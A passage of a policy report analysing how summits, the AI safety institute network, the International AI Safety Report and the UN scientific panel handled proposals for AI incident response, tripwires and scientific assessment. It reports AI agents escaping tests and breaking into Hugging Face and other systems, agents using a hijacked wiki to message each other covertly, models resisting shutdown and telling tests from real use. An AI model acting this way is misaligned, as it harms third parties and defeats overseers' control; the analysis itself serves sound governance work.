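The Seoul statement's only phrase about emergencies is "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". It appears in a list of steps that the signatories "may" take, alongside sharing information about models and jointly creating tests. On the uptake scale this is a weak 2 for tracking incidents, and the grade measures only the text's overlap with a proposal that scientists made later. Contingency plans and tripwires get a 0. The ministers who met the next day were more definite about testing. In the AI Seoul Summit's ministerial statement they "plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets", where appropriate, and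 to work together on testing guidelines, but they made no plans for accidents.

The network first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 in San Francisco, ten weeks after the Venice dialogue. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from the US standards agency NIST, lists ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join as individual members. Kenya joined although it had not signed the statement. China neither signed the statement nor joined the network. The United States became the network's first chair.

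The members had prepared a joint test for the meeting. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on its abilities in several languages and on how often it invented facts that were not in a text it was given. The institutes wanted to find out whether laboratories in different countries could get the same result from the same model, not to measure dangerous abilities. They learned that small differences in method can change the scores. This matters for safety because two governments that measure a model differently may disagree about whether it has crossed a threshold.

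Most of the money announced in San Francisco was for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images and sound generated by AI systems, which people can use for fraud or sexual abuse. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for this research. The network's members agreed that assessments of the risks from advanced AI should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations".

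### A new name and a narrower purpose

In December 2025 the network dropped the word "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members confirmed the change in San Diego, where they met alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as part of the network's "ongoing evolution". The ten members stayed the same, and the UK became the network's coordinator.

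The network's new name describes its work fairly well. The members completed their first joint guidance document at a meeting in Seoul in 2026, and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it. The guidance covers how outside evaluators should choose a benchmark, bring out a model's full abilities, keep logs and make their results comparable with those of others. The Canadian institute added a paper on what evaluators should publish and what they should withhold, such as test questions about biological weapons. The members plan to work next on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

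The network's published work contains no sign that it took up any of the scientists' emergency proposals after Venice. It could have done so, particularly through the head of Singapore's institute, who had signed them.

| Task | Venice proposal | Institute network |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models in comparable ways | Regular tests, with national frameworks that fit together | Joint tests since 2024, guidance document in 2026 |
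| Detecting and responding to incidents | A national authority in each state | The Seoul statement mentions monitoring as a possible step |
| Warning other countries | Incident reporting and a global contingency plan | No published procedure |
| Deciding in advance when to stop | Tripwires | None published |
| Checking that states have adequate rules | The international body | None; the guidance is voluntary |

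Almost all of the overlap between the network and the Venice plan is in the first row. Good testing methods help in an emergency because officials need to know what an escaped model can do. But an institute can spend a year improving a test, while an emergency desk needs someone on duty at all hours with the legal power to give orders. Most of the institutes were set up for research and have no such power.

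### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models autonomously compromised the systems of an uninvolved third party from start to finish.

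The order in which people found out about the Hugging Face breach is the best available test of how governments and companies exchange information in an emergency. The main dates for events inside OpenAI come from summaries of its own technical report in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and in TNW's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which covers the two early warnings.

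| Date in 2026 | Who knew or told whom |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices that models under test are reaching the open internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, says it has told law enforcement, and does not know who is behind it |
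| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An internal tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
| 23 July | A White House official says that the president's technology adviser has been briefed |
| 31 July | European Commission officials say that OpenAI had informed them before the incident became public |

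Accounts of these dates differ. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites a Reuters report in which four people, including Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf, said that the two companies first communicated on 20 July. The four may not have counted a customer's enquiry three days earlier. OpenAI told Reuters that the news agency's report contained inaccuracies but did not say which.

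By OpenAI's dates, nine days passed between the start of the attack and the discovery of its source. Two people told Reuters that the discovery came on 16 July, after Hugging Face's disclosure, which would make the gap five days. Hugging Face had no suspect when it reported the attack, and OpenAI did not yet know it was involved. Information moved faster after the discovery. OpenAI (2026) said it was investigating jointly with Hugging Face, and in an update on 28 July it said it was notifying the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used.

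Covino and colleagues write that no US federal rule obliged companies to report incidents involving models they use internally, and that the OpenAI incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state laws in California, Illinois and New York. Policymakers' knowledge of the incident therefore depended on what OpenAI chose to tell them. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that the adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation, but not who had briefed him or when.

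The nearest thing to an international procedure was Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. It requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the incidents became public. Anthropic had just disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. If the officials were right about OpenAI and were referring to its announcement of 21 July, then by OpenAI's own dates it told the Commission within about a day of finding the evidence.

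It is unclear whether the law obliged OpenAI to do so. TNW points out that the duties in Article 55 begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The Commission also had no power to fine such developers until August.

None of these accounts describes one government warning another under an agreed procedure, and none mentions a role for the institute network. That week, the British institute publicly announced that a model it was testing had tried to hack the institute's own test systems, without doing any damage, according to Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?*. The institute did not name the model's developer.

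### Whether the Venice plan would have helped

Tripwires would have made the biggest difference, and well before the attack. OpenAI's staff saw models reach the internet in late May. On 27 June they had another warning but decided the test could go on. If OpenAI had agreed in advance to stop as soon as a model got out of its test environment, it would have stopped about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", though it added that this was in hindsight.

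A national authority could have helped at two points. If OpenAI had been required to report the escape in May, officials could have asked why the test was still running. When Hugging Face reported the attack in July, an authority could have asked every large developer to check its logs. Hugging Face's public disclosure had a similar effect, but more slowly. By its own account, OpenAI responded to the disclosure the next day, but only as a possible victim.

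Reporting duties are limited because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. In a separate case that came to light in September, for example, OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, until outside researchers found them. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the European Commission. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the EU's code of practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the agents caused measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any.

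The July attack is weaker evidence of the need for the scientists' international body than later events are. The main decisions lay with two companies and the American authorities, and a good domestic system could have handled most of it. Later, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The company and the portal were in different countries. Both countries belong to the institute network, so they already had technical contacts, but the network has no published procedure for such a case.

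### A warning line between Washington and Beijing

China is not in the institute network, so a warning between China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, has to take another route. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*). The dialogue was already planned when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

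The warning line came up publicly after the attack. On 20 September American officials met a Chinese team under Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Later that week, around a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington, the White House announced that the two sides would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold their next high-level exchange by November. ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) described this as an agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote more cautiously in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*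 that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for the line.

In November Bessent said that China and the United States should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If that happens, they will be doing outside the network of safety institutes some of what the network does.

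The channel was still mostly a plan on 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Experts who spoke to VOA differed on when a government should use it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would probably be too minor to meet Chan's threshold. It might meet Triolo's, but Washington would have a clear reason to call only if an American company's agents also reached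 something in China. A low threshold gives earlier warnings, but officials could receive so many that they stop paying attention, and each warning gives a rival information about the state of American or Chinese AI.

Staffing also matters in practice. When the United States and China discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the US sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this "a mismatch". In an emergency, an engineer could end up describing a fault to a diplomat who cannot judge it and has to find someone who can.

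The channel resembles the warning between two authorities in the Venice plan more closely than anything in the summit texts does, and it includes China. The resemblance is poor evidence that the scientists influenced the channel. Rival governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and two years passed between the Venice statement and the American proposal. The July attack is a more obvious prompt. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cited it as a reason sustained communication between the two countries had become more vital.

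### Existing channels or a new body

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues against waiting for a new organisation. It studied earlier crises, including the 2008 financial crash, the COVID-19 pandemic and the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, and found that governments in a crisis mostly use existing arrangements because they don't have time to negotiate new ones. It therefore recommends that they draft agreements in advance. It cites the limits on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in cooling. An American-led draft existed years before countries were willing to accept it, so once they were, they could agree relatively quickly on the Kigali Amendment of 2016. A global contingency plan for AI could also start as a draft among a few interested governments.

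Chatham House considers the institute network the most viable host for international expert teams that would respond to an AI crisis, similar to those the World Health Organization assembles during disease outbreaks. The institutes' staff know each other, and the institutes have tested models together and have agreements with the main developers. But Chatham House says governments would first have to widen the network's mandate. The network's members have since renamed it after measurement and evaluation and have not announced any emergency role for it.

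Developers give many institutes access to unreleased models voluntarily, and they might give less if a wider mandate let the same institute use its findings to halt a test. Governments could avoid this by leaving the power to give orders with another agency and having the institute only advise.

The network's membership is the harder problem. Chatham House suggests starting with allied countries because they already trust each other and share intelligence, which is sensible for speed but leaves out China. A hotline could fill that gap if both governments kept using it. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A government may be least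 willing to use a hotline when relations are bad, which is also when it most needs to explain that an attack was an accident. A body with many members might be somewhat harder to abandon over a bilateral dispute, though a state could still ignore it.

The existing channels are the better starting point for sending warnings and assembling experts, because governments could adapt them within months. They cannot replace the other half of the Venice proposal, in which an international body would ensure that every state has its own tripwires and reporting rules. Triolo told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would both first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an accident that no company has reported, and in July 2026 no federal law required OpenAI to report one.

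## An international scientific assessment of AI

Two governments need a roughly similar understanding of what models can do before they can agree on when a model has become dangerous. At Bletchley Park, governments backed a joint scientific report to provide that understanding, and scientists have updated it since. The report is one of the most durable results of the summits, but the scientists who met at Ditchley had not asked for it in their statement. Those who had asked for something similar mostly had the example of climate change in mind.

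### How the climate panel works

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments but does no research of its own. Two UN agencies founded it in 1988, and almost every country is a member. Its authors read published studies and judge how well the evidence supports each finding.

Governments and scientists divide the work on an assessment roughly as follows:

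1. Member governments agree on the outline of the report.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses the authors.
3. Other experts review the first draft. Experts and governments both comment on the second, and the authors have to respond to the comments.
4. Government delegates go through the short Summary for Policymakers line by line, with authors in the room, and approve it only when no government objects. The summary must stay consistent with the full report, so the authors can resist changes that the evidence doesn't support.

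Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that each IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But because every member government has accepted the wording of the summary, its ministers cannot easily dispute the findings later.

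People who ask for "an IPCC for AI" may want different parts of this process. A body that copied only steps 2 and 3 would produce a literature review by an international team. If it also copied step 4, governments would have a say over the wording and some responsibility for it.

Hardly anyone wants to copy the six-year assessment cycle. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would double ten times in six years, a thousandfold increase. The trend may not last that long, but an assessment could easily be obsolete before delegates approved its summary.

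### Who asked for an IPCC for AI

In December 2018, about five years before the Bletchley summit, the French and Canadian governments announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence modelled on the IPCC. It started work in 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI and never gained the IPCC's standing.

The idea returned in 2023 as AI systems improved. In July, academics including Geoff Mulgan of University College London and Thomas Malone of MIT proposed a global AI observatory, citing the IPCC as a precedent. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that the world needed a similar body for AI. In October, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued for one in the Financial Times. The Carnegie Endowment had also argued for an international expert panel.

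Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, adopted the idea on 26 October, a week before his summit. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said governments should "take inspiration from" the IPCC. He proposed "a truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations attending the summit, which would publish a report on the state of AI science. He also quoted the researchers' May statement on extinction, so he knew of their warnings, but the IPCC was the only model he named for a panel.

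The Ditchley statement came out five days after the speech and contains no call for a scientific assessment. Its signatories wanted a network that would carry out research and work on governance, whereas an assessment summarises existing research. Some of them may have argued for an assessment in private, since Yoshua Bengio was already advising the British government's AI taskforce. On the published record, though, credit for the idea belongs to the politicians, academics and business figures who had been making the comparison with the IPCC.

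### How the British government commissioned the report

In the Bletchley Declaration, countries promised to build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of AI risks but did not mention a report. The declaration therefore gets only a 1 on the uptake scale for an international assessment.

The commission appears in a statement that the British chair issued the next day, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). According to the chair, the countries represented at Bletchley had "agreed to support the development" of an international, independent and inclusive report on frontier AI. The statement ends with a list of the European Union and 29 countries, including China and the United States. That is one country more than the declaration originally listed, because the statement includes Mexico.

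The chair's statement settled most of the assessment's design. The UK commissioned Bengio to lead it and promised a secretariat. He and a group of academics would summarise existing research, identify priorities for further work and publish before the next summit. They would make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

This text gets a 4, the highest grade that governments have reached on any subject covered so far, because it uses the word "agreed", sets a deadline and names a responsible body. It is a modest 4 because most of the countries accepted no duty beyond support, and the host recorded what they had agreed without a line-by-line negotiation of the text. Sunak (2023) made the agreement sound larger in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announcing that "the whole international community has agreed" and that every country had committed to nominate experts.

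In his speech the week before the summit, Sunak had proposed that the panel of nominated experts would publish the report. Under the chair's statement, Bengio's team would write it and the countries' representatives would only advise. The British government had adopted the IPCC's practice of summarising research for governments, but gave governments much less say over the text than the IPCC does.

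Bengio is the clearest link between the report and the scientist dialogues. He agreed to lead the report only weeks after the Ditchley meeting. But the chair's statement identifies him as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, and does not mention the dialogues.

### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

| Publication | Date | Experts who contributed | Who nominated the advisory panel |
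|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report | January 2025 | About 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
| Two short updates | October and November 2025 | Smaller teams | |
| Second full report | February 2026 | More than 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |

The interim report appeared a few days before the Seoul summit, about six months after Bletchley. The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* called it one of the key commitments to emerge from Bletchley. At Seoul, the ministers took note of the report. In paragraph W2 of their statement, they also "resolve to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". This commitment scores 3 because they gave no date or budget for later reports. China did not sign the statement but remained on the advisory panel.

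The ministers also expected the final version before the French summit, and Bengio's team published it on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit opened. The ministers missed the same deadline for their proposals on severe-risk thresholds, but their task was harder. They would have had to agree on how much risk was too much, while Bengio's team had to describe what researchers knew and where they disagreed.

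The report was published on time, but the governments at the Paris summit did not mention it in their statement, even though many of them had commissioned it. They did mention the scientific panel that the UN was planning. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, complained that the governments had made no substantial commitments to AI safety despite the report's publication.

By the autumn of 2025 the first report was already becoming outdated. Bengio's team published two updates before the next full edition, one in October on capabilities and their implications for risk and another in November on safeguards and risk management.

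The full edition of February 2026 has a narrower scope than the first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concentrate on "emerging risks", those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drop subjects such as bias, copyright and environmental damage. They explain that this leaves room for other assessments, including the UN panel's. The narrower scope also brings the report closer to the dialogues' concerns, since its sections on risk cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

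Some of its findings concern work that governments had left undone. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Models also distinguished tests from real use more often than before, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

A team of more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The government nominees, a group of senior advisers and reviewers from industry and civil society then commented on a combined draft. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The writers considered all this feedback and used it "where appropriate". A government nominee could therefore point out a mistake in a sentence or argue against it, but could not remove the sentence.

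All four convenors of the Ditchley dialogue worked on this edition, with Bengio as chair and Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang among the senior advisers. Bengio also recruited sceptics of the more alarming forecasts. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who has argued that AI will spread gradually like earlier technologies, was another senior adviser, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group.

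At the dialogues, the convenors ask governments to adopt red lines and require proof of safety. Under the rule against recommendations, they can describe such measures and the evidence for them in the assessment, but cannot urge anyone to adopt them. Officials may still come across the ideas there. In his foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, picked out dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" safety commitments as practical approaches. The if-then commitments are close to what Bengio and other scientists had proposed in 2023.

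### The American withdrawal

The United States is the only one of the 29 countries on the chair's November 2023 list without a nominee on the 2026 advisory panel. New Zealand, which was not on that list, now has one. China and the UK have taken part throughout.

Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version. The government did not publicly explain why. The decision may have had little to do with the report's contents, since the Trump administration was leaving other international bodies and agreements at the time, including the World Health Organization.

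The report states that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that has supported it. By nominating an adviser, for example, China accepts the process but not each finding. The American decision was therefore partly symbolic, although it removed an official channel between the report's writers and the government with jurisdiction over more leading AI companies than any other.

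### The UN's scientific panel

An expert body advising the UN Secretary-General recommended a UN scientific panel on AI, and governments then promised one in the Global Digital Compact, a digital policy agreement they adopted in September 2024. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations.

The Secretary-General chose 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. This time the United States demanded a vote, and the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial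 Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest.

The members come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Two are from China and two from the United States, despite the American vote. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

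They met for the first time in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, shortly before governments discussed it at a UN meeting in Geneva. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. In a press release, the United Nations (2026) called the preliminary report the "first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The claim to be first depends on the report being global and wider in scope than Bengio's interim report, which came out more than two years earlier. About 30 governments backed Bengio's report, whereas the whole General Assembly gave the UN panel its mandate.

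Besides safety, the UN panel covers health care, farming, jobs, children and the small number of languages in which AI works well. Its members report that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so they have to rely on what others tell them.

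The two assessments largely agree on dangerous AI. Participants at a policy discussion in July thought the reports had helped bring international meetings closer together on the risks, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate groups, because Bengio leads both assessments. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN panel, are also senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the panel's preliminary report cites the Safety Report's October update. A mistake by Bengio and his colleagues may well reach governments through both reports.

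| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Countries at Bletchley, 2023; commissioned by the UK | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Climate change | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Government control of the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | Comments from nominees; the writers decide | None over the preliminary report |
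| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |
| Usual interval | Six to seven years | About a year, with updates | A year, with shorter briefs |
| Permanence | Standing body with member governments | No charter; relies on continued British support | Members appointed for three years |

The Safety Report is the least secure of the three. Its secretariat is split between the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. If a British government lost interest, no treaty or UN resolution would oblige anyone to continue the series. The UN panel has a firmer legal basis, but the resolution didn't define the panel's working methods. Oweke points out that the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves, whereas governments wrote the IPCC's rules.

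### Independent authors or government ownership

Oweke thinks that a scientific body loses credibility when governments interfere too much and loses relevance when it has no connection with them. When governments designed the UN panel, they disagreed over how much influence they should have. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

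The main argument for government ownership is that a minister who has approved a finding will struggle to call it alarmist later. Governments had not approved the findings of the January 2025 Safety Report, so two weeks later they could leave it out of the Paris statement without contradicting themselves. Governments also have priorities that scientists may neglect. In the UN's consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group that put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

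Government approval of a scientific finding doesn't guarantee action. Governments have approved the IPCC's summaries for more than three decades, and global emissions have risen for most of that time. A government that has approved a finding will find it harder to deny, but it can still accept that a danger exists and decide that the remedy costs too much.

Independent authors can work faster and write things that negotiators would remove. At Bletchley, governments dropped a passage about AI systems that might seek influence at people's expense. The members of the UN panel write in their preliminary report that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI "are lacking". They add that, in laboratory tests, AI systems trying to avoid being shut down have violated safety instructions. The panel has members from China, the United States, Russia and Iran. Government delegates from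 those countries, negotiating the text line by line, would probably have settled on wording closer to Bletchley's.

The American withdrawal is an even better argument for independence. If the Safety Report had needed the consent of every government that commissioned it, the United States could have blocked the 2026 edition or demanded changes in return for its support. Because the authors had full control, they could publish it without American support.

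The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests a compromise in which a separate advisory council could review the UN panel's annual report and add footnotes. This would make objections visible without changing the scientists' conclusions. It would probably add some delay, and dozens of political footnotes might make the report hard to use, but this seems better than a veto.

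Independent authorship is the stronger design while AI changes this quickly, but keeping governments away from the text does not by itself make the authors independent. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) note that the panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and that it has published no declarations of its members' interests. Dignum had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

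Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel is supposed to record disagreements among scientists but presents a "smoothed broad consensus". They ask why the panel gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and suspect that the choice reflects the research interests of its most prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranked its topics, so that readers can tell whether the ranking was a considered judgement or just a result of who was on the panel.

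The same question applies to the Safety Report, whose chair, Bengio, has publicly called for strict limits on AI. A government that dislikes the findings can easily cite his views to dismiss them. His views do not make the findings wrong, and the many reviewers give some protection against a one-sided reading of the research.

Even if every member published a full list of interests, much of the evidence about the most capable models would still come from the companies that build them. Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel for warning about developers' assessments of their own systems while relying heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Neither assessment team can demand a company's test results. To check those results independently, scientists would need the kind of access to models, staff and records that the Venice group wanted for auditors.

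## Demands that no summit text adopted

The Bletchley and Seoul texts contain at least a weak counterpart to external evaluation, but governments left other ideas from the scientists out of everything they adopted at the three summits. The table lists seven such demands and one judgement about risk, with the wording that comes closest.

| Scientists' proposal or wording | Dialogue | Nearest summit wording |
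|---|---|---|
| Registration of powerful models and training runs | Ditchley, Beijing, Venice | Companies share details with governments "as appropriate" (Seoul companies) |
| Monitoring of large data centres | Ditchley | "environmentally friendly data centers" (Seoul ministers) |
| Ability to shut down a system and all its copies | Ditchley | "the capacity for meaningful human oversight" (Seoul ministers) |
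| Market access tied to global standards | Beijing, Venice | "avoiding market concentration" (Paris) |
| One third of AI research budgets for safety | Ditchley, Beijing | "sufficient resources" (Seoul companies) |
| Global safety and verification funds | Venice | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI (Paris) |
| Safety kept apart from strategic competition | Venice | "an inclusive global dialogue" (Bletchley) |
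| The words "existential risk" | Ditchley, Beijing | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (Bletchley) |

All eight demands score 0 in the government texts, because most of the near matches share little more than a word with the proposal. For instance, the ministers at Seoul mentioned data centres because of their effect on the environment. The companies score 1 on spending because they promised to "continually invest" in their ability to manage risk.

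The scientists first called for verification funds, and for separating safety from competition, in Venice in September 2024. The Bletchley and Seoul summits had already taken place, so only the Paris text could have included these demands.

### Registers and data centres

At Ditchley the scientists wanted developers to register models above a certain level of capability. In Beijing they added training runs and allowed a threshold based on computing power, which is easier to apply because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common approximation is

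*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of computing operations, *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 1 trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the developer would have to register before it started.

Filling in a registration form takes a company little effort, but the Beijing group, in the text published by IDAIS, also wanted registration to give governments "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". A register with that power works like a licensing system, and waiting for a licence could delay a product by months. Developers would object to the delay and to telling officials about unannounced models.

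Monitoring data centres would help a government find developers that hadn't registered. A data centre with 30,000 chips, each averaging 40% of a peak 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need a little over three months of training to reach 10²⁶ operations. It would use tens of megawatts of electricity, so it would be hard to hide. But an inspector outside the building can't tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The operator would have to hand over records, and cloud companies would object that their customers' work is confidential.

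The United States already had a limited version of both measures. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report their location and computing power. American officials agreed to the Bletchley and Seoul texts while the order was in force, but neither text mentions such reports. The summits came closest to this idea in a discussion at Bletchley. The UK government's Chair's Summary records a suggestion that governments should test models early in training runs, which would require them to know about the runs.

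### Switching off every copy

The Ditchley group called for the "immediate termination" of any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies, and asked governments to cooperate in building and maintaining the ability to do this. For a model that runs only on known servers, the procedure is fairly clear. The developer keeps a list of everywhere the model runs. When a regulator orders a shutdown, the developer and its cloud providers disable their copies, regulators abroad give the same order to companies in their countries, and customers switch to a backup.

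Customers would bear much of the burden. A hospital that uses the model to schedule operations would need a second supplier or staff who could schedule them by hand. Governments might also dislike depending on a service that a foreign regulator could switch off overnight. Developers of open models would have the strongest objection. Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, a government that wanted to guarantee that every copy could be shut down would in practice have to ban developers from publishing weights.

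Participants at Bletchley discussed "an infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure, according to the Chair's Summary, but the countries didn't include it in their declaration. Even that switch would turn off the model only in one power station or hospital, and other copies would keep running.

### Closing markets to countries with weak rules

If a country failed the international audit that the Beijing group proposed, its companies would presumably lose the right to sell their AI systems in countries that passed. Civil aviation has a similar arrangement. The American regulator assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to international standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the United States.

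Shutting foreign companies out of a market would be harder to enforce for AI than for aviation. An airline has to land in a country to serve it, but an AI company can sell access to a model over the internet, so governments would have to block foreign services or penalise local firms for using them. The threat of exclusion would also be weak unless the largest markets took part. If the United States stayed out, American developers would keep their home market, and people in the participating countries would lose access to some of the best models.

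A government that joined would let outsiders audit its laws and might have to ban a product that its voters liked. The United States and China would probably both object to such an audit. Poorer countries could fear losing access under standards written by richer ones, and an excluded country could complain that the ban broke world trade rules.

### One third of a research budget

Suppose a developer spends $6 billion a year on AI research and development, including $300 million (5%) on safety. The one-third rule would leave it two choices.

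| | Now | Same total budget | Other research protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $0.30 billion | $2.00 billion | $2.85 billion |
| Other AI research | $5.70 billion | $4.00 billion | $5.70 billion |
| Total | $6.00 billion | $6.00 billion | $8.55 billion |

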